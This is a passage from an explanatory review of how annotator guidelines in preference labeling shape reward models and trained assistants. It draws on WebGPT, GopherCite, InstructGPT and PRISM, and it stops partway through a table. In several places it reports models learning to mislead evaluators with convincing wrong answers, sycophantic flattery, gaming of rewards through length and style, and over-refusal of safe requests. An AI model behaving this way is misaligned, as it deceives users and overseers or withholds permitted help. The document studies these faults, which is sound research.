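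The researchers also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. When these models were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests the problem came from imperfect rewards, including those learned from human judgments. If annotators let confident errors through while labeling, the model can learn to make errors that later evaluators miss even when they check.

### Requiring the model to show its evidence

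A developer can make checking easier by requiring the model to supply evidence. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write an answer with references. Annotators judged whether each claim was *supported*, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. The team did not require them to research the facts independently, which it thought would be difficult and subjective.

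For each answer, the annotator rated how trustworthy the sources were and marked every claim for relevance and support. The annotator then compared the two answers on several qualities and chose the more useful one overall. Unsupported information mattered most in this final choice.

Comparisons took about ten minutes each, and OpenAI paid by the hour. At that rate, the project's 21,500 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 hours. For most of the project, annotators could skip every step except the overall rating 90% of the time. Nakano and colleagues used only the overall rating in training, because adding some of the other ratings did not significantly improve the reward model. Marking individual claims may have made annotators more careful, but it isn't possible to tell from the project whether it did.

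In the WebGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues argue that annotators agree more often when they judge whether references support a claim rather than whether the claim is true. Their annotators agreed 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's, who mostly worked without references. The similar rates are weak evidence against the claim, because the tasks differed and WebGPT's figure counts half an agreement when one annotator calls a tie and the other states a preference.

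*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that had to support its answers with an exact quotation, which the software prevented it from altering. Annotators recorded whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the answer they preferred. They were to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false or needed more information to be convinced, so they could use their own knowledge to reject a claim but not to make up for missing evidence.

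To train GopherCite, DeepMind used data only from annotators who had matched the researchers' preferences on at least 85% of a test set. The model's answers were both plausible and supported for 80% of the questions in a factual set and 67% of those in a set that asked for explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions for which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

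Requiring a quotation would have helped with the election pair. The wrong answer was presented as coming from an official website, and an accurate quotation from such a site would have shown the figure of 538 electors next to the answer's 270. Checking a short quotation also takes much less time than searching a 5,000-token passage.

The drawback is that the model chooses the quotation. Menick and colleagues found that their model could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources, and they did nothing to screen out unreliable sources. Similarly, when WebGPT was asked whether someone who makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and relied on an unreliable source. An annotator who only compares the claim with the quotation would accept this answer.

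Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards models for picking references that annotators will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Citations also make answers look more authoritative, which could lead users to trust them too much. The researchers suggest training models to give annotators evidence both for and against a claim.

### Help from search engines and language models

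OpenAI also tried asking annotators to search. To compare WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit, Nakano and colleagues removed the references and hired new annotators. They gave the annotators about a page of instructions, which asked them to use a search engine for any claim that wasn't obvious to them and warned them about subtle or invented errors. The annotators preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. The researchers trusted this comparison less than the one with references, partly because checking an answer often takes expertise even with a search engine.

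Search results may not help annotators who ignore them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways to help people judge whether statements were true. Search results alone made no detectable difference to their accuracy, whether the assisting model was right or wrong about the statement. When people saw the model's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided people on the statements it had misjudged. No form of assistance made them fully accurate on the statements the model had judged correctly, so they also sometimes rejected good advice.

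Two studies also found that the kind of help matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people different tools for judging AI answers. Compared with having only the source document, an explanation by a language model made people more likely to accept the answers, while a selection of relevant passages made them less likely to, and sometimes too reluctant. *Show me the evidence* (2026) compared different explanations of an AI system's fact-checking and concluded that access to the underlying evidence strongly affected people's decisions. Neither study collected preference labels, but the same tools would probably influence annotators in the same way.

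These results favor showing annotators relevant passages before any verdict from a model, although some annotators will skip the passages. The results also suggest that letting annotators consult a chatbot on their own is risky, but a ban like NVIDIA's can be hard to enforce. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media under a headline stating that OpenAI's trainers had "cheated with AI". If an annotator copies a chatbot's verdict, the developer pays for a human check but gets the chatbot's opinion, including any mistakes it shares with the model being trained.

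### Questions outside an annotator's knowledge

In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report that Google had stopped letting contracted raters skip prompts for its Gemini models when they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. The new guidance read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note saying they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it involved harmful content that required a special consent form.

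One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. Someone who knows no medicine can tell whether an answer about chemotherapy is readable. But if a developer turned that rating into a single overall preference and ignored the rater's note, a clear but dangerous answer could beat an accurate one. Separate ratings for format and accuracy, with an option to leave accuracy blank, would avoid this.

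Skipping works only if annotators recognize what they don't know. The person who half remembers 270 electors would not skip the election question. Skipping also leaves specialist prompts unlabeled unless the developer has specialists to label them.

Experts can catch errors that others miss, but they need time. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study knew the language, could run the code and had a financial incentive to be right, yet they accepted almost half of the wrong programs that the model wrote after RLHF. If a developer hires doctors to compare medical answers but gives them only two minutes per pair, their judgments may mainly be better-informed first impressions.

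### Separating the instruction from time and tools

None of these studies isolates the effect of telling annotators to check facts. WebGPT's annotators had detailed instructions, references, ten minutes per comparison and hourly pay together. Different annotators, with different instructions, compared WebGPT's answers with Reddit's, but they also judged different answers and had no references. Hosking and colleagues asked annotators directly about factual errors, but had no matching group that looked for errors without being asked about them. Wen and colleagues changed the model but kept the instructions and time limits the same.

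A direct test would randomly assign annotators to groups and give every group the same pairs of responses, some with known errors. One group would get the usual instructions, and another would get the same instructions plus a sentence telling them to check facts. Both would have the same time, pay and tools. Other groups would get extra paid time or a search tool, with and without the added sentence. If the researchers also recorded searches, they could distinguish annotators who never checked from those who checked and found nothing.

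A developer could run a smaller test during ordinary work by planting responses with known errors and counting how often annotators reject them. Dead links would be convenient errors to start with because software can identify them. Anthropic could have counted how often annotators chose a response with a dead link over one without, then moved the warning about links from the separate page to the comparison screen and counted again.

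## Should annotators judge as the user or by their own values?

Annotators don't have to choose a point of view to check a fact, such as that the United States has 538 electors. In many other comparisons, which response is better depends on whose point of view they take. Guideline writers can ask annotators to choose the response they prefer themselves, the one this user would prefer, the one most people would prefer, or the one the assistant should give.

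### One essay, four answers

Suppose a user asks for an essay arguing that the voting age should be 16, and asks that it leave out the other side. The annotator sees a one-sided essay, the same essay with a closing note that it omits the opposing case, a balanced essay, and an outline of arguments for the user to write up.

| Question | Her choice | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which do I prefer? | Balanced essay | She is undecided about the voting age and wants to read both sides |
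| Which would this user prefer? | One-sided essay | The user asked for it |
| Which would most people prefer? | One-sided essay with a note | She thinks most people accept persuasive writing that admits what it is |
| Which should the assistant give? | Outline | She suspects this is homework, which students should write themselves |

Some of these answers rest on guesses. She has no survey of what most people think, and the user may be a speechwriter.

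What the assistant *should* do is also ambiguous, because "should" can refer to the annotator's own values or to the developer's rules. OpenAI's 2022 guidance for reviewers let ChatGPT write an argument for using more fossil fuels, so it would probably have allowed the one-sided essay too, whatever the annotator thinks about homework.

The four answers rarely differ on plain questions of fact, and requests like the essay are a minority. In InstructGPT's reward-model training data, 7.7% of prompts asked for opinionated content and 1.1% for a moral judgment. But people also differ over length, tone and detail, which come up in nearly every comparison.

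### What published instructions ask

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT contain all four questions. Annotators were to infer what the user wanted and skip prompts where the task was very unclear. For borderline cases, they were to ask which output they would rather receive themselves. They also had to consider what the assistant should do, even if the user would have preferred something else, because the instructions ranked truthfulness above helpfulness. In a separate task on toxic language, annotators were to label a text slightly toxic if "some people" could consider it toxic, which required predicting strangers' reactions.

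In the borderline test, annotators imagine themselves in the user's place, so their own tastes affect their judgments. Someone who hates long answers will imagine a user who hates them too. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had not written the prompts and could misread what a user intended.

It also wasn't always clear who the user was. The customer who typed a prompt might be building a product for other people, and the instructions told annotators to consider harm to these end users. Customers and end users can want different things. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform as long as possible.

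Anthropic's annotators wrote their own requests in 2022, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted. The detailed instructions told them to ask whether a response was a reasonable attempt to "directly help me". The same page also described what the assistant should do, such as politely refusing highly inappropriate requests. An annotator who wanted help with something illegal would therefore have had to rate down a response that provided it. In the red-teaming task, Bai and colleagues separated the two points of view completely. An annotator played a user who wanted to rob a bank, and training treated the response that helped this user most as the worse one.

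Even in the helpfulness task, the annotators were unusual users because the researchers suggested requests to them, such as rewriting a Reddit post in the style of a *New York Times* article. An annotator who makes that request because it was suggested can say which version reads better, but doesn't need either one.

A guideline can also fail to specify whose point of view annotators should take. Coyne observes that an instruction to evaluate whether an output is offensive allows several interpretations of the annotator's role. One annotator may label an output offensive because it offends them, and another because they think it would offend other people, but the two labels look identical in the data.

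### People who rate answers to their own questions

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies in which annotators rated responses to their own prompts. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Participants rated up to four opening responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guideline on what makes a response good. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings.

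Before the conversations, participants rated from 0 to 100 how important various qualities were in a language model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Alignment with their values averaged 54, and the answers varied much more. A developer can therefore assume that nearly everyone wants accurate answers, but people differ more on whether an assistant should share their values.

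People's general views also predicted their particular choices poorly. After a conversation, participants rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing their favorite model, and these ratings correlated only weakly with their earlier, general ones. Kirk and colleagues caution that the topics, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Still, it suggests that a person's views on how assistants should behave can differ from what they like in a response.

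PRISM also gives a reason to doubt guesses about who wrote a prompt. The researchers sorted most of the opening prompts into 22 topics. Some groups raised certain topics more often than others did, but people of varied backgrounds wrote prompts on every topic. An annotator who assumes that a question about abortion or immigration comes from a particular kind of person will often be wrong.

Nobody in PRISM predicted anyone else's ratings, but the data would allow a good test of whether people can. New annotators could read the prompts and responses, and half could report their own preferences while the other half predicted those of the person who wrote the prompt. Researchers could then compare both sets of answers with the scores that person gave. Another group could also read the short description each PRISM participant wrote of their own values. A brief search found no study that had done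 this, or that had otherwise compared responses while changing only the perspective annotators judged from, though the search was far from complete.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had annotators compare responses from the perspective of an assigned persona, on tasks that required them to understand code. Two annotators agreed 94.4% of the time on the original prompts and 40.0% on prompts that added the persona's own requirements. Annotators took on a persona for both sets, so the drop doesn't show the effect of perspective. The sample was very small, and agreement on the personalized prompts varied widely, with a reported spread of 43 points around the average. The personalized prompts and responses also tended to be longer, and several annotators said they sometimes skimmed the longest ones.

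### Predicting what offends other people

The best direct evidence on how well people predict others' judgments comes from a related task, judging whether comments are offensive. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) collected judgments of 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. About 20 Americans judged each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. They said whether it offended them and whether it would offend people with other political identities. The researchers compared these predictions with those people's own answers.

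Democrats and Independents predicted each other's reactions reasonably well, but both did poorly with Republicans. Republicans were the worst at predicting the other groups. One comment called for Donald Trump and everyone associated with the insurrection to go to prison. Republicans found it offensive and expected Independents to feel the same, but Independents didn't.

Predictions agreed most when Democrats and Independents predicted what would offend Republicans, but those predictions were poor. A team of Democrats and Independents judging on Republicans' behalf would therefore pass a consistency check while misjudging what offends Republicans. Weerasooriya and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 play a member of one group and predict the reactions of another, but its answers were closer to those of automated moderation tools than to people's.

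Predicting what a group finds offensive is probably harder than predicting what a user wants from a clear request. The user who asked for a one-sided essay stated a preference outright. The study is more relevant to what a prompt leaves out, such as how blunt the user would like the answer to be. Some prompts leave even the main request unclear, and 7.9% of prompts in InstructGPT's test data were labeled as having unclear intent. Knowing more about the user may not help much. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model with access to people's personal details still correctly predicted which answer they would prefer to receive only about 60% of the time.

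### When a guess beats a report

Annotators who know nothing about a user except the prompt can only guess what most people who write such prompts would want. That guess can still be more accurate than their own taste.

Suppose 70% of people who request a persuasive essay want it without a note about the other side, 30% want the note, and annotators' own preferences split the same way. If annotators report their own preferences, 70% of the labels favor the version without the note, and one annotator's choice matches a randomly chosen user's 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If annotators predict what the user wants, and they all know which version is more popular, they all choose the version without the note and match 70% of users.

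But the labels are now unanimous, so the reward model cannot learn that three users in ten wanted the note. The score gap, which would have been about 0.85 with honest reports, can keep growing for as long as training continues. Coyne makes a related distinction between annotators who are good at detecting what a community believes and annotators who form a cross-section of it. A developer who wants to please the typical user needs good detectors, while one who wants to know how opinion divides needs the cross-section and should ask its members what they themselves prefer.

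In this example, predicting users' preferences beats reporting one's own only if annotators identify the more popular version more than 70% of the time. If they all share a mistaken stereotype and choose the less popular version, they match only 30% of users.

### Flattery and other problems with serving the user

The strongest reason to judge as the user is that it respects the user's aims. An annotator who opposes votes at 16 might mark down a good essay in favor of them because she dislikes its conclusion. If most of the team shares her view, the assistant may learn to argue that side badly, and the user won't know why.

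Annotators who judge as the user may reward flattery. For example, a writer asks whether a first novel is ready to send to agents. One response praises it, and the other says the opening chapters drag. An annotator who asks which reply the writer would prefer may well choose the praise, while one who asks which would help the writer should choose the criticism. Ouyang and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Iason Gabriel that separates people's intentions from their interests and values, and say they chose inferred intention for simplicity. A guideline could make the same distinction by telling annotators to judge what would help the user achieve their goal, even if it disappoints them.

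Having annotators judge replies to their own requests doesn't remove this risk, because writers like praise for their own work at least as much as praise for a stranger's. An annotator with no stake in the novel may judge the two replies more honestly, as long as the guideline doesn't require choosing the reply that would please the writer.

Some users also have aims that nobody should serve. If a user wants a letter that will frighten an elderly relative into changing a will, an annotator judging as that user would prefer the most frightening draft. A written rule against helping with abuse would settle this case, and annotators would apply it more consistently than their own values. But when no rule covers a harmful request, the annotator's own values may be the only basis for rating a harmful response lower.

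### Whose values the labels would contain

People know their own preferences better than they know anyone else's, even if those preferences are sometimes unstable. But when annotators judge by their own values, a developer learns only about the people it hired. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) compared how different people rated the same comments for offensiveness. Black participants gave significantly higher ratings than every other racial group, while men and women didn't differ significantly. A team with no Black annotators would probably have rated the comments as less offensive overall, even with every annotator answering sincerely.

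Recruitment can unintentionally skew the political balance of a team. In a pilot on Mechanical Turk, Weerasooriya and colleagues recruited a pool that was 66% Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents. They then set quotas, and the final pool was 35%, 35% and 30%. If a comment offended 35% of Democrats, 80% of Republicans and 45% of Independents, it would offend 46% of the pilot pool and 54% of the final one, so the change in recruitment alone would flip the majority verdict.

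InstructGPT's annotators were quite different from the users whose prompts they judged. Of the 19 annotators who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The users were OpenAI customers, and for most of the project OpenAI picked them from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which tilted the group toward people in those employees' networks. When annotators and users differ this much, annotators' own preferences are a poorer guide to what users want, and their predictions of users' preferences are likely to be worse too.

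Anthropic's 2022 assistant expressed the kind of opinion that might come from a small group of annotators. When a user asked about plastic straws, it replied that they are unnecessary and environmentally harmful and that "we" should replace them. About 20 people, all in the US, had produced most of the training comparisons. Bai and colleagues didn't trace this opinion to its source, and the model could equally have learned it from the text it was trained on before any annotator was involved.

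For the voting-age essay, a developer could ask the annotator whether each response did what the user requested and, separately, whether it broke a written rule. She could answer both questions without drawing on her own opinion about voting at 16. If both responses followed the request and broke no rule, she would still have to choose between them. If the guidelines tell her to choose by the user's taste, they should give her evidence of it, such as the user's earlier messages.

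## Do guideline choices show up in the trained models?

Telling annotators to reward caution makes the assistant more cautious only if the instruction changes which responses they choose, the reward model learns the new pattern, and training on that reward model then changes what the assistant writes. The InstructGPT researchers called for more study of how different instructions affect labels and, ultimately, the model's behavior. Most of the evidence since then covers only one or two of these steps.

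The hate-speech experiment is good evidence for the first step, since randomly chosen groups labeled the same posts very differently under different instructions. The later steps are harder to test because developers rarely pay to have the same data labeled twice.

### New annotators, same guideline

Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted the fifth group's choices almost as well as the choices of the groups they were trained on (69.6% against 72.4%). Two annotators agreed with each other about 72% of the time, so the models predicted the choices of the annotators in their training data about as well as another annotator would have.

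This shows that what the models learned carries over to new people under one guideline, but not what would happen under another, because all five groups worked from the same instructions and could ask questions in the same chat room. If the instructions led everyone to favor hedged answers, a model trained on four groups would learn that habit and so predict the fifth group's choices well. The models could also be just as accurate if the annotators all ignored the guideline but already had similar tastes.

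A developer could measure a guideline's effect by having two similar groups label the same pairs under different guidelines, training a reward model on each set of labels, and testing both models on both sets. Suppose each model predicts 72% of the labels made under its own guideline, and the guidelines lead to opposite verdicts on 10% of pairs. If those pairs are as predictable as the rest, each model will predict about 68% of the other guideline's labels (0.9 × 72% + 0.1 × 28%). That drop is larger than the one between InstructGPT's groups.

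Many rules concern only one kind of request. A rule about medical advice might reverse 2% of all verdicts and lower overall accuracy by less than a point, even if it greatly changed how the assistant answers medical questions. The developer would have to look at the medical pairs separately to see the effect.

### Does agreement make better training data?

Developers often write guidelines to raise agreement, so it matters whether reward models learn more from pairs that people agree on. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) tested this with the summary comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 project. Agreement ranged from an even split among 22 annotators, on two summaries of a question about a road trip, to a pair where all 22 chose the same summary.

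The researchers trained four reward models, each on a different set of 2,000 pairs. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one covered a range of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. They then compared the models' scores for news summaries with experts' ratings. The table shows the correlations, on a scale from -1 to 1, for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
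|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | -0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate at predicting choices on new pairs, and the one trained on pairs with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The latter result is unsurprising, because a label is little better than random when annotators split 11 to 11. NVIDIA's reward model for HelpSteer2-Preference also did better without the pairs on which annotators disagreed most.

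More surprisingly, the choice of pairs changed what the reward model treated as quality. All the labels came from the same project, but the model trained on near-unanimous pairs tracked factual consistency much better, while the one trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels tracked coherence and relevance better. Gooding and Mansoor think people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality.

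They also used the reward models to train a small summarizer. The reward model trained on a spread of agreement levels gave the best results before the summarizer began to overfit, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement data gave the worst. They measured the results by word overlap with reference summaries, which is a crude test. The random sample also closely resembled the spread, so there is little evidence that developers need to balance agreement levels deliberately.

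These results aren't evidence against clear guidelines. Keeping only unanimous pairs removes hard cases from the data, while a clear rule can help people agree on those cases so that they stay in. The study varied the pairs but not the instructions, so it can't show whether agreement produced by a rule is as useful as agreement that comes from one response being plainly better.

### Stricter protocols for human annotators

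Liu and colleagues came closer to testing written guidance on people. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on public benchmarks. The same annotators then checked three different sets of preference pairs, with more help each time, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set.

| What annotators had | Reward-model score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
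| Notes on each pair as well, including a guideline for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Language models wrote the notes, which covered the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what qualities a user would want. People who checked a sample rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

The 0.7-point gain with the notes is weak evidence that they helped, because reward models trained on the three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The full protocol's further gain of 2.1 points is too large for those differences to explain. But the protocol added web searches, help from language models and rules for different kinds of task all at once, and checking facts and running code might account for the whole improvement.

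There is stronger evidence that human checking as a whole improves reward models. After eight rounds of data collection, the process that used human-verified labels scored 83.0, while one that relied only on language models and a reward model scored 74.5.

The improvement also carried over to assistants. The researchers trained two assistants by reinforcement learning, once with their new reward model and once with their previous one of the same size. The assistant based on Meta's Llama averaged 40.9 on four benchmarks with the new reward model and 31.6 with the old one. The one based on Alibaba's Qwen averaged 52.3 with the new and 45.9 with the old. The new reward model had also learned from far more data, so the gains can't all be due to better checking.

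The results may also overstate how well the protocol works. Annotators concentrated on objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues noticed that the benchmarks also mostly contained pairs with a clear winner. A guideline on tone or political balance could therefore change an assistant considerably without affecting its benchmark scores. The researchers acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences.

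### Traces in public datasets

Liu and colleagues also used the same method to train a reward model on each of 39 public datasets. Annotators had very different instructions for some of these datasets. The table shows how accurately three of the reward models predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, and how they scored on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the response with better content when the other has the more appealing style.

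| Source of the labels | What annotators were to judge | Chatbot Arena votes | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes | Whatever they liked | 69.4% | 58.4% |
| NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 | Mainly substance | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness and red-teaming data | Harm | 41.9% | 56.3% |

These results are what one would expect if annotators' instructions affected the reward models. The model trained on unguided votes was the best of the 39 models at predicting such votes but did much worse than NVIDIA's model on RM-Bench. The model trained on judgments of harm usually favored the response that Arena voters had rejected.

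This is only a correlation, because the prompts, responses and people differed as well. RM-Bench also includes mathematics and code, where voters may have been wrong more often than NVIDIA's annotators.

### Changing only a model annotator's prompt

Model annotators allow a cleaner experiment, because a researcher can change the prompt and keep everything else the same. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score four responses to each request from 0 to 9, using six different prompts. It turned the scores into preference pairs and, for each prompt, trained a copy of the same small assistant on an equal number of pairs. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

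The table shows the assistants' average scores on five benchmarks: MT-Bench, WildBench, ArenaHard, LiveBench and the Eurus suite. Together these cover conversation, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Prompt for the model annotator | Average score |
|---|---|
| One response at a time, no guideline | 43.45 |
| Two responses, no guideline | 41.47 |
| Two responses, general guideline | 41.30 |
| Two responses, written explanation | 41.75 |
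| Two responses, general guideline and explanation | 41.23 |
| Two responses, checklist for the request and explanation | 40.33 |

The assistant scored 34.03 before this training, so every prompt improved its score, and the simplest prompt improved it most. He et al. conclude that short prompts make better use of an annotator's own judgment than complex protocols do. They report consistent results with a different annotator model and different requests, so the ranking probably isn't specific to one dataset.

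But the largest gap between neighboring rows, about two points, is between scoring one response and scoring two side by side, and is unrelated to guidelines. No prompt combined a single response with a guideline, so a guideline might have improved the winning prompt.

The general guideline made results worse by 0.17 points without an explanation and by 0.52 with one. It was hardly a guideline like OpenAI's. It defined a score of 6 or 7 as a strong response with minor room for improvement, but didn't specify what made a response strong. It would not have helped an annotator choose between the useful answer about basil and the accurate one.

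The checklist prompt lost another 0.9 points. A much smaller model had written the checklist's four to seven yes-or-no questions, and the annotator had to base its score largely on how many got a "yes". He et al. blame faults in the checklists for narrowing the annotator's judgment. That seems plausible, but the result may apply only to hastily written checklists, since physicians' checklists and those based on a reference answer did well in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

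The gap between the simplest prompt and the checklist also depends on the choice of benchmarks. About 80% of it comes from MT-Bench, WildBench and ArenaHard, where another language model judges the responses. A model annotator giving its general impression may share some of that judge's preferences.

It's also uncertain how far any of this applies to people. A model rereads the whole prompt for every response, while a person may forget parts of a guideline within hours. A model given no guideline still has everything it learned in training about what people like. In Upwork's experiment, rewording instructions changed models' verdicts much more than people's, so an extra paragraph may also affect models more. People also struggle to score responses consistently when they see them one at a time, so the winning format could easily be a poor choice for them.

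Developers can't assume that giving human annotators extra guidance helps. They have to measure the effect in the trained assistant, and average scores may not reveal it. Anthropic's longer list of principles, for example, mainly gave finer control over particular harms.

### Faults that developers blame on labels

Researchers often notice a fault in a trained model and look for its cause in the labels. They have tested some of the proposed causes by changing the data or the reward, but others are still guesses.

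| Fault | Suggested cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing safe requests | Labels included too few bad refusals | OpenAI added some, and the assistant refused less |
| Persuading people of wrong answers | Rewards for seeming correct | Models rewarded for actual correctness misled people less |
| Preferring style to substance | Labels that reward style | Reward models trained on better-checked data did it less |
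| Flattery | People prefer agreement and praise | Patterns in preference data |
| Hedging | An instruction to reward humility | The researchers' suspicion |
| Accepting false premises | Few such prompts in training | The researchers' suspicion |

Length is the most familiar case of style outweighing substance. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) cites a 2023 finding by Singhal and colleagues that reward models often rely heavily on the length of an answer. This shortcut is easy to learn, because if the longer response wins 60% of comparisons, a reward model that uses only length will be right 60% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time and InstructGPT's reward models were right 72% of the time, so the gain from using length alone would be nearly half as large as theirs.

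The cause is clear in an example from the same paper, in which researchers labeled responses with a program that combined simple rules about surface features. In one case, the program ranked a longer, more detailed answer above a better, concise one. In another, someone asked what year Nebraska joined the Union, and the program selected the reply "What year?" The researchers could trace these mistakes to rules they had written. Nobody can inspect a human annotator's rules this way, so when longer answers win, it may be because length impresses people or because the answers contain more of what the user needed.

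Skywork's reward models show that training data can greatly reduce a model's dependence on style. The older 8-billion-parameter model chose the better response 74.2% of the time when both responses had similar styles, but only 49.3% of the time when the worse response had the better style. For the newer model of the same size, the figures were 95.0% and 86.5%. The comparison doesn't show which change to the data helped.

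Liu and colleagues also mention an early observation that reward models tended to rely on shortcuts such as text format when the training data mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences. If this holds more widely, a developer who combines labels from two contradictory guidelines, such as an old version and its revision, may get a reward model that favors tidy formatting instead of following either one. They call the finding under-studied and give no figures for it.

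There is evidence of a bias toward flattery in the labels themselves. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed some of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and found that annotators were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it too flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, but the update also included other changes. The users who gave those ratings had no guideline, so the episode is better evidence about unguided feedback than about trained annotators.

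The explanation for hedging is weaker still. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instruction to reward epistemic humility caused it, but they didn't train a model without that instruction. InstructGPT also sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed one to "some experts". The researchers suspected this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise. If they were right, a better guideline would have done little unless annotators also saw more such prompts.

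OpenAI deliberately used annotator instructions to steer GPT-4, for instance by telling annotators to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. It reports in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model was still brittle after this training and sometimes behaved badly on prompts for which the instructions were "underspecified". OpenAI was in a good position to judge whether gaps in its instructions affected the model, but it did not base this diagnosis on an experiment.

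To fix the bad behavior, OpenAI rewrote some conflicting training data and added a reward from a GPT-4 classifier, with weights chosen to overcome the reward model's undesired preferences. That was sensible for a product, but even if the behavior disappeared, the fix would not show whether the missing instructions had caused it. To test that, OpenAI could have completed the instructions, had annotators relabel the affected prompts, and retrained the model with everything else unchanged.

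## Whose judgment are annotators meant to supply?

A well-run experiment could show that a new guideline made an assistant more willing to quote offensive words, but whether that was an improvement would depend on whose judgment the labels were supposed to reflect.

Suppose a user asks about the meaning of a rap lyric that contains a slur. One response quotes the lyric in full, and the other replaces the slur with asterisks. Seven of ten annotators prefer the full quotation, but the researchers who wrote the guideline prefer the asterisks. What should the researchers do with these labels?

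Coyne describes three roles for annotators, and each implies a different answer. If annotators *extend* the designers' judgment, seven of them made a mistake and the researchers can overrule them. If annotators supply *evidence*, the researchers have reason to think they may be wrong, either about whether the quotation is harmful or about what the public finds offensive. If annotators have *authority*, the researchers should train the model to quote the line even if they remain unconvinced, much as a government obeys a court ruling it disagrees with.

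### What follows from each role

Some researchers want annotators to judge as the researchers would, and need them only because they can't judge every pair themselves. These researchers should hire people who make the same choices they would, ask which response best fits the company's policy, and test candidates against gold labels. Agreement between annotators is also a fair check, because everyone is aiming at the same target. For the same reason, the researchers can treat most disagreement as noise and remove it by majority vote.

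Evidence about facts has to come from people who know the subject, such as pharmacists for questions about drug doses. If they agree, that is some sign that their answer is right. Coyne associates gold labels with extension, but such labels can also test factual knowledge if the researchers have checked the answer independently, for instance in a reference book. Otherwise the test could exclude pharmacists who know more than the researchers.

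The usual argument for a majority vote on facts is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 11 annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 92% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, as can happen with a persuasive false answer, the majority will be right 25% of the time.

Annotators can also supply evidence about public opinion, which requires no expertise. A developer can ask a representative sample for their own reactions, or hire people who are good at predicting other people's. With a representative sample, the researchers' own opinions are irrelevant, and low agreement is a finding about the public rather than an annotation error. The developer should therefore record that 70% preferred the quotation, not just that it won. Predictions of public opinion can be right or wrong, so a developer could check them against a survey.

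Authority is harder to acquire, and Coyne doesn't think a single annotator has any just by being hired. A group may have some if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to follow their decisions. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Its members would decide what the system should be able to say, so it would make no sense to test them against the researchers or each other. How to combine their votes depends on fairness as well as accuracy. Majority rule is the usual default, but a minority that loses every vote has less reason to accept the result than people who win on other questions.

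| Role | Whom to select | Typical question | Gold labels from researchers | Agreement between annotators | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers do | Which response best fits our policy? | Fair test | Fair test | Majority |
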